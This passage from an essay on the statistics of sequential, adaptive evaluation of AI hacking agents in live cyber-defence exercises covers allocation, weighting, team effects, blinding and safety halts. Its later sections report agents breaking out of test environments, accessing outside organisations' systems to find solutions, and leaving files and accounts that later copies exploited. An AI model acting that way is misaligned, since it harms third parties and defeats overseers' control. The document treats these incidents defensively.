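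Suppose the evaluators think an attacker is equally likely to be weak or strong. Against a company's security team, a weak attacker wins 20% of its matches and a strong one wins 50%, as in the running example. Overall the attacker has a 35% chance of winning the next match. If it wins, the probability that it is strong rises to 71%, which leaves 0.863 bits of uncertainty. If it loses, the probability falls to 38%, which leaves 0.961 bits. The expected gain is

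1 − (0.35 × 0.863 + 0.65 × 0.961) ≈ 0.073 bits

The evaluators could also hire students or an elite team. The logistic model fixes the strong attacker's chances once the weak one's are known, and the costs here are hypothetical:

| Team | Weak attacker wins | Strong attacker wins | Expected gain | Cost of a match | Gain per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 94% | 0.033 bits | $4,000 | 0.084 bits |
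| Company team | 20% | 50% | 0.073 bits | $12,500 | 0.058 bits |
| Elite team | 6% | 20% | 0.033 bits | $20,000 | 0.017 bits |

If money is the limit, the students are the best choice. If the organisers have a fixed number of days, the company team is better, because one match against it provides more than twice as much information as one against the students. The elite team is the worst choice in both cases because, although a win against it would be striking, even a strong attacker rarely gets one.

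The table depends on the model's assumption that a single number describes an attacker's strength against every defender. An agent that beats students by guessing default passwords may be useless against a company that has none. The evaluators would then learn very little about the company team from the student matches, however cheap those matches were.

### The best match depends on the question

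To rank attackers, evaluators should schedule matches for those whose order is still unclear, since another match for an attacker that already leads by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the ranking. The defending team should be close to the attackers' level. By the approximate formula from the last section, a fixed comparison of the weak and strong attackers needs about 28 matches per attacker against the company team and about 67 against the students.

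Estimating average success calls for a different choice. Suppose that half the networks the evaluators care about are ordinary and half are hardened, and that an attacker wins 35% of its matches on ordinary networks and 5% on hardened ones. Its average is exactly 20%. Results vary more on ordinary networks, so those deserve more matches. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey sampling, makes the number of matches of each kind proportional to

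share of the target × √(p(1 − p))

This gives 12 of the 17 matches to ordinary networks and 5 to hardened ones. The evaluators then calculate the two success rates separately and average them. The variance is about 12% lower than with an even split, roughly the same reduction as two extra matches would give. But the evaluators would need to know both rates in advance to get the full benefit.

For a rule-in claim, which matches count depends on how the claim is worded. A claim about company teams requires matches against company teams, while one about the average over both kinds of network requires matches on both, in known proportions. If the claim is that the attacker exceeds 20% on each kind separately, the evaluators should play most of their matches on the kind where that is hardest to establish.

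### Rules that work when matches are cheap

Automated tests already choose the next question in several ways. Computerised adaptive testing, which comes from school and professional exams, gives candidates questions near their own level. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends it to language models whose answers are scored on a continuous scale. Using 2% of the full evaluation budget, the method produced rankings with a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.73 with the true order, against 0.61 for random selection. Ignoring ties, that means about 86% of pairs were in the right order instead of 80%. Stopping the test once confidence was high enough saved a further 32% of the questions and 42% of the cost compared with a test of fixed length.

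Another approach drops systems that are clearly losing. *On speeding up language model evaluation* treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machine to try next. A few samples are often enough to show that a method is much worse than the rest, so the remaining budget can go to the better ones. The approach found the best method with 5–15% of the usual resources, partly by predicting missing results from similar ones. In both cases, the full test is big enough that a small share of it still provides many results, but two per cent of a 17-match exercise is only about a third of a match.

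Dropping systems also distorts their records. If every attacker plays one match and only the winners play a second, an attacker with a true win rate of 50% finishes with a record of 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. Its average recorded rate is 37.5%. The average is too low because attackers that are unlucky in the first match play no more matches that could raise their record, while the lucky ones play on and their records tend to move back towards their true rate.

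*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that keeps ranking claims valid under this kind of selection. People compare two models' answers and say which they prefer. SERPANT runs an e-process, the running measure of evidence from earlier, for each pairwise test. It limits the chance of making even one false claim across all pairs, no matter when the evaluators stop. It uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next, and focuses on pairs that are important and hard to separate. A variant looks only for the top few models.

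Attackers in a live exercise don't play each other, so evaluators would have to compare two of them by sending each against the same team. With four attackers, evaluators could make 12 claims that one is better than another. The simplest way to keep the total risk of a false claim at 5% is to raise the evidence threshold for each from 20 to 12 × 20 = 240. A gambler betting that A is better than B would then have to multiply the starting stake by 240. Even by staking everything and doubling the money each time A wins where B loses, the gambler would need eight such results in a row. Each result takes two matches, so settling one claim would take at least 16.

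### Steering towards the winner

Doctors also wanted to steer allocation so that fewer patients would get the worse treatment. In response-adaptive allocation, the chance of receiving each treatment changes with the results. Thompson sampling, which dates from the 1930s, sets that chance equal to the posterior probability that the treatment is best. With uniform priors, after one success on treatment A and one failure on treatment B, the next patient has an 83% chance of receiving A.

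Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, warn against judging all response-adaptive rules by the worst of them. They simulated a 200-patient trial of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of simulations, compared with 7% for assignment by coin toss. Several other response-adaptive rules did this in at most 1% of simulations.

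They also show that equal groups don't always give the most power, contrary to common belief. With win-or-lose outcomes, power is highest when each group's size is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the attacker's success rate, as in Neyman allocation. But the gain can be tiny. For attackers with rates of 20% and 50%, the best split gives them 44% and 56% of the matches, which saves about 1% of the matches needed with equal groups.

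Nobody in an exercise benefits when the attacker wins, so the ethical reason for giving the winner more matches does not apply. Thompson sampling could still suit evaluators searching for the scenario where an attacker is most dangerous, because it assigns most matches to scenarios where the attacker has done well. Favouring the winner can work very badly for comparing attackers, as a famous example from medicine shows.

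### The trial with one control patient

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, which lets damaged lungs rest. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan expected about 90% of newborns with severe lung failure to survive with ECMO and 10% without it. They wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save lives.

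Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their compromise, called randomized play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A random draw chooses each baby's treatment, and the ball goes back. If the baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other.

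The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight draws were all ECMO, and all eight babies survived. The stopping rule then ended the random draws, and two more babies received ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

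That imbalance was not a freak result. If every baby on ECMO survives, the chance of eight more ECMO draws after the first two babies is

3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11 ≈ 27%

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that two or three pairs of balls would have been a better start. With three pairs, the same run would have had a probability of about 8%.

The single control patient was also the sickest baby in the trial, as critics pointed out at the time. Statisticians disagreed about how strong the evidence was. *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials* (Begg, 1990) discusses an analysis by L. J. Wei that gave a p-value of 0.051 when it took the urn into account. Wei put the p-value at 0.001 for an analysis that assumed ordinary randomisation. Fisher's exact test, which treats the group sizes and number of deaths as fixed, gives 1/12, or 0.083. All three analyses use the same 12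 babies but make different assumptions about what other results the trial could have produced.

A team in Boston therefore ran a second trial. They randomised babies equally between conventional treatment and ECMO until four had died in one group, then gave everyone the other treatment (Ware, 1989, *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*). Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and all nine on ECMO survived. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

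In the hospitals' own records, 11 of 13 similar babies had died under conventional treatment, so the doctors had expected about 20% to survive. In the trial, 60% of the ten control babies did. The group was small and its patients may have differed from the earlier ones, but a trial with a single control patient could not have shown that the old records might be a poor guide.

In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the evidence for ECMO was already sufficient and that the second trial was unethical. Later results support his view of the treatment. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, a review of four trials found that 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without it. The steered trial had picked the right treatment but failed to convince people. The *UK collaborative randomised trial of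 neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, published in 1996, still described ECMO's value for these babies as controversial.

An exercise that compares a new attacker with an old one could end the same way, with the old attacker having played only one match, against the best team on the list. The evaluators would have less excuse than the doctors did, because they can set a minimum number of matches for each attacker.

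### Why steered matches give the wrong average

The attacker that wins 35% of its matches on ordinary networks and 5% on hardened ones is exactly at the 20% threshold. Suppose the evaluators prefer informative matches and give each match an 80% chance of being on an ordinary network, where the odds are closer to even. The attacker's chance of winning a match becomes

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 29%

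If the evaluators still make the rule-in claim at 7 wins in 17, the false-alarm rate rises from 3.8% to about 20%. If they choose hardened networks 80% of the time, the attacker wins only 11% of its matches and looks much safer than it is.

Evaluators can repair the average if they choose each match by a random draw and write down the probabilities first. They then weight each result by

share of the target / chance of selection

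This is inverse-probability weighting. A kind of match that the draw rarely selects gets a large weight, to stand in for those the evaluators did not play. Here is a possible record for the evaluators who prefer hard tests:

| Network | Share of the target | Chance of selection | Weight | Matches | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hardened | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 12 | 1 |

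The attacker won 2 of 15 matches, or 13%. The weighted estimate is

(1 × 2.5 + 1 × 0.625) / 15 ≈ 21%

The weighted estimate is close to the true 20% partly by luck, but over many exercises it is right on average. The selection probabilities may change from match to match as results come in, provided that the evaluators fix them before each draw and none is zero. If the evaluators drop hardened networks, no weight can recover the missing results, and no one can calculate a weight if a director picks the next team on a hunch.

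Steering the matches this way increases the variance of the estimate. If the attacker had won one more of its three matches on ordinary networks, the estimate would have risen from 21% to 37.5%. In an unweighted record of 15 matches, one more win raises the estimate by less than 7 percentage points. The variance per match is 0.41 with steering and 0.16 when each network is equally likely to be chosen, so the 15 steered matches give about as precise an estimate as six unsteered ones.

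In this example, choosing ordinary networks more often instead lowers the variance. With an 80% chance of an ordinary network and the right weights, the variance per match falls to 0.13, because the extra matches go where the results vary most. But before the first match, the evaluators may not know which networks will give the most variable results.

Weighted results also need a different test, since 7 wins no longer mean the same thing. Evaluators can bet on the weighted score, but a rule-out claim then takes many more matches. The gambler who bets against a rate of 20% or more must stake little enough to survive an attacker's win with a weight of 2.5. Each loss by the attacker then multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.087, instead of 1.25. Reaching the threshold of 20 therefore takes 36 straight losses, compared with 14 in the unsteered exercise.

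Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, address the same problem for tests with a fixed set of questions. They use older models' answers to predict which questions a new model will get right, then choose the questions that should shrink a confidence sequence fastest. A question that helps to exclude high success rates may do little to exclude low ones, so at each step their rule favours questions that should speed up the slower of the two. Wrong predictions leave the interval valid but make it shrink more slowly. A very uneven choice of questions also slows it, because small selection probabilities limit the size of the bets. Hsu and Shekhar therefore mix their rule with some uniform sampling, which gives every question the same chance. In some of their experiments, uniform sampling alone beat the more complex rules.

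### Deciding where to use expensive people

Choosing matches adaptively is more attractive when some measurements need scarce experts and others need only a computer. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, study organisations that use people and AI together and want to know whether the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone. To find out, the organisations must repeat some tasks without the AI, which takes expert time, and others without the people, which takes only computing.

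Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, begins with a small pilot in which every task runs all three ways. The pilot sets the chance that each later task gets each kind of repeat. Within limits, that chance is proportional to

√(λ × unpredictability / cost) / distance from the threshold

Unpredictability measures how badly the pilot's model predicts the missing result, and λ shifts effort towards whichever comparison is harder to settle. All else being equal, a repeat that costs four times as much is half as likely to be chosen. Every task keeps some chance of both kinds of repeat, and weights correct the final estimates, as in the network example.

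In simulations, Khosravi and Huo measured how often each method correctly concluded that the combination was better than both alternatives:

| Situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% |
| One kind of repeat costs five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| Both comparisons equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |

The version of Neyman allocation in this test accounts for unpredictability and cost but ignores the distance from the threshold. TEAM-DESIGN does better than it when there is a clear bottleneck and worse when there isn't, because a noisy pilot can then make it direct repeats to a difference that doesn't exist. TEAM-DESIGN's rate of false claims stayed below 4% even when Khosravi and Huo deliberately made the pilot misleading. On data built from a real study of chest X-rays, with a fifth of the possible repeats, its typical error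 on the harder comparison was 0.0104, against 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. That is a clear improvement, but the error was still as large as the true gain, which was only about 0.010.

An exercise could borrow the idea by running every scenario against software defenders and giving a random few to staffed teams. The software results would serve as predictions, and the staffed matches would be used to correct them. If a scenario with a 20% chance of a staffed match got one, its correction would be multiplied by five. The obstacle is the pilot, which Khosravi and Huo do not count against the budget. Six pilot matches would use up a third of a 17-match exercise and still show only roughly where people and software differ.

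### When a balanced schedule is better

Organisers can use a match's result to choose the next match only if they have the result before they choose. If they fix tomorrow's pairings this evening, today's results can affect tomorrow's matches but not this afternoon's. If all the teams play at once, no match can be chosen using the results of another. Teams are the hardest to reschedule because they are booked weeks ahead. The attacker is software, so the organisers can change it in minutes, and they can switch scenarios if they have built more than one. A practical exercise would therefore keep the team timetable fixed and use earlier results to choose only the attacker or the scenario.

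In the Michigan trial, the statisticians put coded random treatment assignments in sealed envelopes, without knowing which code meant ECMO. They prepared spares in case a second baby qualified before they knew the first baby's outcome. A referee could prepare envelopes for the next two matches in the same way, and keep the probabilities secret from the defenders, who might otherwise use them to guess how the attacker is doing.

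A balanced schedule is also more reliable if defenders improve or tire. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of a 100-patient trial in which two equally good treatments both improved over time. Under one rule that strongly favoured the apparent winner, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% as the improvement grew to 24 percentage points. The rate stayed just above 5% under a rule that kept the groups more even.

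The case for balance is strong in the running example, which has one attacker and a claim about its success rate. The evaluators could play eight matches on ordinary networks and eight on hardened ones, in random order within each pair, and choose the network type for the last match at random. Perfect steering would gain them about two matches, while poor steering could lose them more than half of the 17. Steering makes more sense before the staffed matches begin, when the evaluators may have 20 scenarios and software defenders that cost little to run. They can search those scenarios as unevenly as they like, choose a few for the staffed teams, and make a claim only about the ones they chose.

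## What changes when the opponents are people who learn and tire?

The error rates in the earlier designs depend on the attacker having the same chance of winning every match and on no match affecting another. Organisers can come close to this with software defenders by resetting them after each match, but human defenders remember the last attack, discuss it with each other and read alerts less carefully late in a long shift.

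### Learning and fatigue

Suppose the defenders improve as the running example goes on:

| Matches | Attacker's chance of winning each match |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 50% |
| 7–11 | 35% |
| 12–17 | 20% |

The attacker's average over the whole exercise is 35%. With the cut-offs for every match (4 wins within 5, 5 within 8, 6 within 12 or 7 within 17), the evaluators make the rule-in claim in 49% of exercises, and about two-thirds of those claims come within the first eight matches. An exercise that stops after 4 wins in 5 reports only the first phase. Its claim is true for defenders who have barely met the attacker, but false for the practised defenders of the last six matches, where the rate is exactly 20%. Correcting for early looks doesn't help, because the later matches never took place. (Early stops also favour lucky records, which is a separate problem for the next section.)

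Fatigue has the opposite effect. If the same three rates occur in reverse order, the attacker wins half its matches once the defenders are tired. But the rule that stops for futility after at most 1 win in 8 matches would end 40% of exercises before then.

Evaluators can't rely on the results to reveal such a change. If they play all 17 matches and compare the first six with the last six, using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, they would detect a fall from 50% to 20% only 14% of the time. They should still publish the results in match order, but a non-significant difference is no evidence that the rate was steady.

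Evaluators have to decide beforehand which defenders their claim is about. A company that has never faced an AI attacker resembles a fresh team, so a claim about such companies needs teams that play once each, or a rule that only a team's first match counts. A claim about experienced defenders needs practice matches that don't count. These can be fairly cheap because the attacker is software and nobody has to score them. If the claim is about the average over a whole week of attacks, the evaluators shouldn't stop before the week is over unless the verdict is already settled.

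The organisers should also fix the length of shifts and rest breaks, and postpone any discussion of the attacks until the last match is over. People who run training exercises often want that discussion as soon as possible, because participants learn most from it.

Starting each match with a fresh copy of the agent should make the attacker easier to keep constant, but it is not enough if the new copy can reach something an earlier copy wrote. In July 2026, during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used accounts and files the first had left behind.

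### Sixteen matches that count as ten

An exercise with four defending teams could include 16 matches, four per team. If some teams are much better than others, those matches provide less information than 16 matches against 16 different teams. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) defines the effective sample size as the number of uncorrelated observations that would give the same precision. The usual calculation uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of total variance that comes from differences between defending teams.

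Medical trials have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) describes the standard correction, the design effect. If each team plays m matches,

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

effective matches = matches played / design effect

A correlation of 0.2 would arise, for example, if the attacker won 38% of its matches against half of all teams and 2% against the other half. With four matches per team, the design effect is 1.6, so 16 matches give as much information as 10 independent ones. Doubling the exercise to 32 matches with the same four teams would raise this effective number only to 13.3. Eight teams playing two matches each would also reach 13.3, with only 16 matches in total.

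The order of play determines how soon that information arrives:

| Matches played | Effective matches, one team finishing before the next starts | Effective matches, every team playing once per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 (25% of the total) | 4.0 (40%) |
| 8 | 5.0 (50%) | 6.7 (67%) |
| 12 | 7.5 (75%) | 8.6 (86%) |
| 16 | 10.0 (100%) | 10.0 (100%) |

Playing in rounds is better because each team's first match gives more information than its later ones. Counting matches therefore understates the information fraction after the first round, giving 25% when the true figure is 40%. Using the true figure raises the error that an O'Brien–Fleming type of spending curve allows at that look from under 0.01% to 0.19%. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (2022) similarly proposes timing looks by effective sample size in trials where patients' outcomes arrive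 late and the maximum number of patients is fixed.

The correction has two weaknesses. It assumes that any two matches by the same team are equally alike, whereas matches on the same day may be more alike than matches a week apart. It also needs a value for ρ, which nobody can estimate well from four teams. The evaluators should choose a cautious value beforehand and show how much the result depends on it. The 16 matches count as 16 independent matches at ρ = 0, but as only 6.4 at ρ = 0.5. Evaluators who don't want to choose a value can score each team once, as in the earlier method with one bet per team.

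### Why it is better to stop after a complete round

Suppose the attacker wins 38% of its matches against teams 1 and 2, and 2% against teams 3 and 4, for an average of 20% across the four teams. If the exercise stops after six matches, when teams 1 and 2 have played twice and teams 3 and 4 once, the attacker's expected success rate is 26%. After eight matches, when every team has played twice, it is 20% again.

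With several attackers, a complete block is one in which each team meets each attacker once. Suppose two equally strong attackers, A and B, face four teams that lose 50% of their first matches and 20% of their second. Two teams meet A first and the other two meet B first. If the exercise stops once the teams that began with A have also played B, A has met only fresh teams and wins 50% on average, while B has met two fresh teams and two practised ones and wins 35%. After the last two matches of the block, both average 35%. The order within a block also needs to be balanced, because an attacker that always went first would win 50% of its matches and its rival 20%, even in a complete block.

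Evaluators lose little efficiency by stopping only between rounds. With one attacker and four teams, they could make the rule-in claim at 4 wins in the first 4 matches, 5 in 8, 6 in 12 or 7 in 16. If the teams are alike, the false-alarm rate is 3.7% and the power is 79%. When the attacker is at the concern level, the exercise takes 11.7 matches on average, compared with 10.9 under the design in which evaluators check the results after every match.

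Differences between teams are a bigger problem. If each team is equally likely to be of the 38% or the 2% kind, this design has a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. Requiring 6 wins in 8 matches, 7 in 12 or 8 in 16 lowers that rate to 2.9%, but also reduces power to about 61%, even if the teams turn out to be alike. This is a strong reason to recruit more teams instead of playing more matches with the same ones.

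Early stopping can still be worthwhile when people are treated in groups. *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Grayling and Robertson, 2018) examines trials in which hospitals or other groups switch to a new treatment one after another. Its best sequential designs needed up to 30% fewer measurements on average when the treatment had no effect, without increasing the maximum number of measurements.

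### A real timetable: six teams in three days

*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to plan attacks for defence exercises. The researchers wanted to know whether defenders found its attacks as useful for training as attacks written by experts. The timetable at Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise in 2025 ruled out a complete block design for this comparison.

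Six blue teams each faced three scenarios over three days. All six played the same two human-written scenarios, which left room for one AEGIS scenario per team. Teams 1 to 3 played scenario A and teams 4 to 6 played scenario B, so any difference between A and B could come from the teams rather than the scenarios. At one scenario a day, a fourth day would have let every team play both.

The design suited Tung and colleagues' question, because each person rated both human-written scenarios and one AEGIS scenario without knowing which was which. The ratings were practically the same. But only 75 of the 129 participants gave usable answers, and they came from six teams. If opinions within a team had an intraclass correlation of just 0.05, those 75 people would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

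The same format could hold 18 win-or-lose matches, one more than the running example. Because all six teams would play at once, evaluators could stop early only on the first or second evening. With ρ = 0.2, they would have 47% of the information after the first day and 78% after the second.

A new scenario is also hard to add at short notice. Writing two attack paths for the exercise took up to 30 person-months of expert work. AEGIS cut this kind of work to days, according to Tung and colleagues, though its attacks were simpler than the human-written ones. Organisers who expect to need a spare scenario should build and test it before the teams arrive.

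### Matches still running when the rule says stop

A fourth win in match 5 may stop the exercise while match 6 is still under way. Statisticians call data that arrive after such a stop "overrunning". In *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "pipeline" data when the outcomes of people already in the trial are not in yet.

There can be a lot of late data. Researchers stopped recruiting for ASCLEPIOS, a stroke trial, after an analysis of 140 patients found the drug ineffective. The final analysis included 229 patients, because outcomes took 90 days to measure and recruitment had continued in the meantime.

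Late results can also undo a conclusion. In *Overrunning in clinical trials*, Baldi, Azzolina and colleagues (2020) simulated trials that had only just crossed their boundary. With some methods of analysis, 5–10% more data could lower the chance of confirming the conclusion to below 60%. A result that only just reaches a boundary is often partly due to luck, so the next results are likely to be less extreme.

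One of those methods, deletion, replaces the look that stopped the trial with a new one that includes the late data. In the exercise, a loss in match 6 would leave the attacker with 4 wins in 6 matches, one short of the cut-off for that length, and the claim would fail. If the attacker is at the concern level, this would happen half the time. Another method analyses the early and late data separately and combines them with weights fixed in advance. In the simulations it never reversed a conclusion, even when the drug did nothing, so late data have almost no effect on the result. Baldi and colleagues don't recommend one method for every trial.

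Asikanius and colleagues, who include regulators and company statisticians, argue that researchers can reject a hypothesis only once. Later data can improve the estimate of the effect but can't cancel the rejection. They note that European guidance is less clear, because it seems to favour decisions based on all the available data. Their rule is better for an exercise. The false-alarm rate of 4.8% is already based on letting the claim stand once the attacker reaches the cut-off. Letting a later loss cancel the claim would reduce false alarms, but also power. Choosing between the rules after match 6 ends would be worse than using either one.

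A match that finishes after the decision to stop should still appear in the published record. *GOST*, a design for treatment trials in a pandemic, adds late patients to the final analysis only if the decision to stop did not change their treatment. An exercise can meet the same condition if nobody tells the players about the decision until all running matches have ended. If the defenders hear that the exercise is over and start packing up, their match belongs in an appendix. Evaluators who plan to run several matches at once can avoid the problem by looking at the results only after the whole batch has finished.

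### Changes to the model, its tools or the scoring

During a week-long exercise, a developer may release a better version of its model, or an update may break one of the agent's tools. The simplest protection is to freeze the model version, instructions, tools and computing budget before the first match. The developer should agree in writing not to change the model on its servers during the exercise. The organisers should also run one attack by the intended route to check that it works. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some of its July runs had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope.

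If the model or its tools do change, the evaluators should start a new count, as they would after improving a weak agent. The FDA draft on adaptive trials covers only planned changes, and for some of them it suggests combining the results from before and after with weights fixed in advance. An e-process can also combine results, without normal approximations. Suppose the old version won 3 of 4 matches, giving evidence of 9.8 against a 20% success rate, and the new version won 3 of 5, giving 6.1. Neither reaches the required 20, but their product is about 60, so the evaluators can claim that at least one version has a success rate above 20%. They can't say which one, so this is little use for deciding whether to release the new version.

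Changes to the scoring are easier to repair if the organisers keep full logs. Suppose the referee realises after match 7 that the rules don't say whether a damaged copy of the file counts as a win. Someone who doesn't know the score should write the missing rule, and referees who don't know the score either can then apply it to all matches, old and new. The evaluators should publish the results under both readings. If the old logs lack enough detail for this, the evaluators should count the matches before the change separately.

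The same principle applies to faults that affect only some matches. If a tool breaks, the evaluators should use the time it broke to decide which matches were affected, before anyone looks at who won. Otherwise it is tempting to blame every surprising loss on a technical fault.

### Who may know the score?

Defenders may relax if they learn that the AI is losing, or take fewer risks with their own network if they learn that the AI is winning. A developer who wants to avoid a rule-in claim could find a reason to postpone the remaining matches. Referees can also unintentionally affect the result through their borderline decisions. The FDA draft gives a medical example in which doctors and patients who hear of a disappointing early result may take it as proof that the drug doesn't work and drop out.

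According to the draft, the independent committee that sees a trial's interim results should include a statistician experienced in interim looks and have a written charter covering meetings, confidentiality and recommendations. A separate group of statisticians prepares the figures and has no other role in the trial. The committee sends its recommendation to designated company staff outside the trial team. If the committee recommends continuing, the company should be able to act without seeing the results. If it recommends stopping, the company may see the main findings before deciding.

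For a 17-match exercise, adding a second person and a one-page charter to the single tally-keeper suggested earlier is enough to keep these roles apart:

- A tally-keeper receives each referee's signed result and enters it in a spreadsheet that contains the stopping rule.
- An outside reader, preferably a statistician from another organisation, sees the tally at the planned looks and tells the organisers only "continue" or "stop".

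The outside reader can also decide whether to follow a non-binding futility rule. The charter should list reasons that may justify ignoring it, such as a fault in the agent's tools. Both people should record everyone who has seen the tally and when, so that readers of the final report can judge whether a leak might have caused a change in the results.

Complete secrecy is impossible. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can read the agent's logs and work out most of the results, so the frozen settings are then the main protection. Telling the defenders as little as possible about their opponent also helps. The participants in Singapore did not know which scenario AI had planned, and an exercise with several attackers could likewise hide which one each team is facing.

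Stopping only after complete rounds also reveals less to the teams. In the four-team design, if play continues into the third round, they learn only that the attacker has won at most 4 of the first 8 matches, which most teams would probably have guessed.

### Safety halts

A safety halt stops a match, whatever the score, because continuing might harm someone. Incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 show why live exercises need a procedure for this. OpenAI (2026) reported that models in an internal hacking test had broken out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. AISI found that agents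 had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its reviewers found suspicious logs. But some of the activity had begun much earlier, up to three months before in Anthropic's case. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, not from anyone watching the test. AISI now plans monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

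A live exercise should therefore have a safety officer who watches the agent and its network traffic throughout each match. The officer needs to be able to halt a match at once, without consulting the outside reader or calculating anything. Anyone else who sees the agent leave the test network should also be able to call a halt. Because the officer will inevitably see who is winning, they should not help decide whether the evidence justifies stopping. The outside reader should not be able to prolong an unsafe match to get another useful result.

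The organisers also need to decide in advance how to count a halted match. Discarding it and playing another can bias the result. Anthropic and AISI both describe agents that went outside the test when they were having trouble with the intended task, so halts may be more common in matches that the attacker is losing. Suppose an attacker with a true win rate of 20% causes a halt in 30% of the matches it would otherwise lose, and in none that it would win. If the organisers replay the halted matches, the attacker will win 26% of the matches that count, and the false-alarm rate of the fixed test will rise from 3.8% to about 13%.

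A cautious rule is to count a halted match against whichever claim the evaluators want to make, so it is a loss for the attacker in a rule-in claim and a win in a rule-out claim. Halts then can't raise either error rate, whatever caused them. If the attacker won 6 of 15 finished matches and two more were halted, its record is between 6 and 8 wins in 17, and the evaluators can't make a rule-in claim. However, a halted match counts as a win for either claim if the agent had already met the written definition of a win, inside the permitted network, before the halt.

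This rule makes rule-out claims harder to support. After 13 losses and one halt, the attacker has one nominal win, and the evaluators would need 22 matches in total to exclude a rate of 20%. The organisers can reasonably replay a match if something unrelated to either side, such as a power cut, interrupted it. When Tung and colleagues tried two existing hacking agents before building AEGIS, infrastructure problems ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. Someone who doesn't know the score should decide whether an interruption qualifies for a replay, using a list written before the exercise.

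The halt should appear near the top of the published results, however it affects the count. An agent that attacks outside systems is dangerous even if it loses to the defenders, and a success rate doesn't show that.

After a serious halt, the organisers should pause every match until they know what happened. They may then have to change the test before resuming. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, and OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter settings. If the agent could download tools from the internet in the first nine matches but not in the tenth, the organisers should start a new count with the tenth.

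If the exercise can't resume, a claim that had already reached its cut-off still stands. Otherwise, the evaluators may be able to take a last look at the results, using whatever error allowance remains. Asikanius and colleagues describe this adjustment for trials that end with less data than planned, and warn that it is valid only if the shortfall is unrelated to the results. In the running example, the adjustment wouldn't help after 12 matches, because an attacker with a true rate of 20% wins at least 5 of 12 matches 7.3% of the time, so the claim would still need 6 wins.

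## What success rate can be reported after an early stop?

A rule-in claim is only that the AI's success rate is above 20%. Readers will also want an estimate of the rate, but wins divided by matches is usually too high when an exercise stops on a good run. Under the likelihood-ratio rule with a threshold of 20, the earliest possible claim comes after four wins in four matches. The observed rate is then 100%, but an attacker with a true rate of 50% would also win its first four matches in one exercise out of 16.

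### How stopping distorts the rate

With at most 17 matches, this rule can make a claim at only ten win-loss records, ranging from 4 wins in 4 matches to 8 wins in 17. The observed success rate after a claim is therefore at least 47%, however weak the attacker is. It averages 65% for an attacker whose true rate is 50% and 64% for one whose true rate is 20%, for whom the claim is a false alarm, so the observed rate alone barely distinguishes the two.

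The fixed test has a milder form of the same problem. It gives a false alarm only if the attacker wins at least 7 times in 17, so an attacker with a true success rate of 20% has an average observed rate of 43% when it triggers a false alarm.

Exercises that end without a claim err in the other direction. For an attacker with a true rate of 50%, the full picture is:

| How the exercise ends | Share of exercises | Average observed rate |
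|---|---|---|
| Claim at match 4 or 5 | 19% | 87% |
| Claim at matches 7 to 17 | 55% | 58% |
| No claim after 17 matches | 26% | 35% |
| All exercises, each counted once | 100% | 57% |

The overall average is still too high because a lucky exercise of four matches counts as much as an unlucky one of 17. Dividing total wins by total matches instead gives a rate that approaches 50% as the number of exercises grows, because the attacker has an even chance in each match, regardless of why the evaluators decided to hold it. An organisation that tests the same attacker many times can use this rate, provided it includes every exercise. If it excluded the early-stopped exercises as unreliable, the rest would average only about 37%.

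Futility stops produce low observed rates for the same reason. If the rule stops the exercise because the attacker has won at most 1 of 8 matches, the observed rate can only be 0% or 12.5%. For an attacker whose true rate is 35%, the observed rate after such a stop averages 10%.

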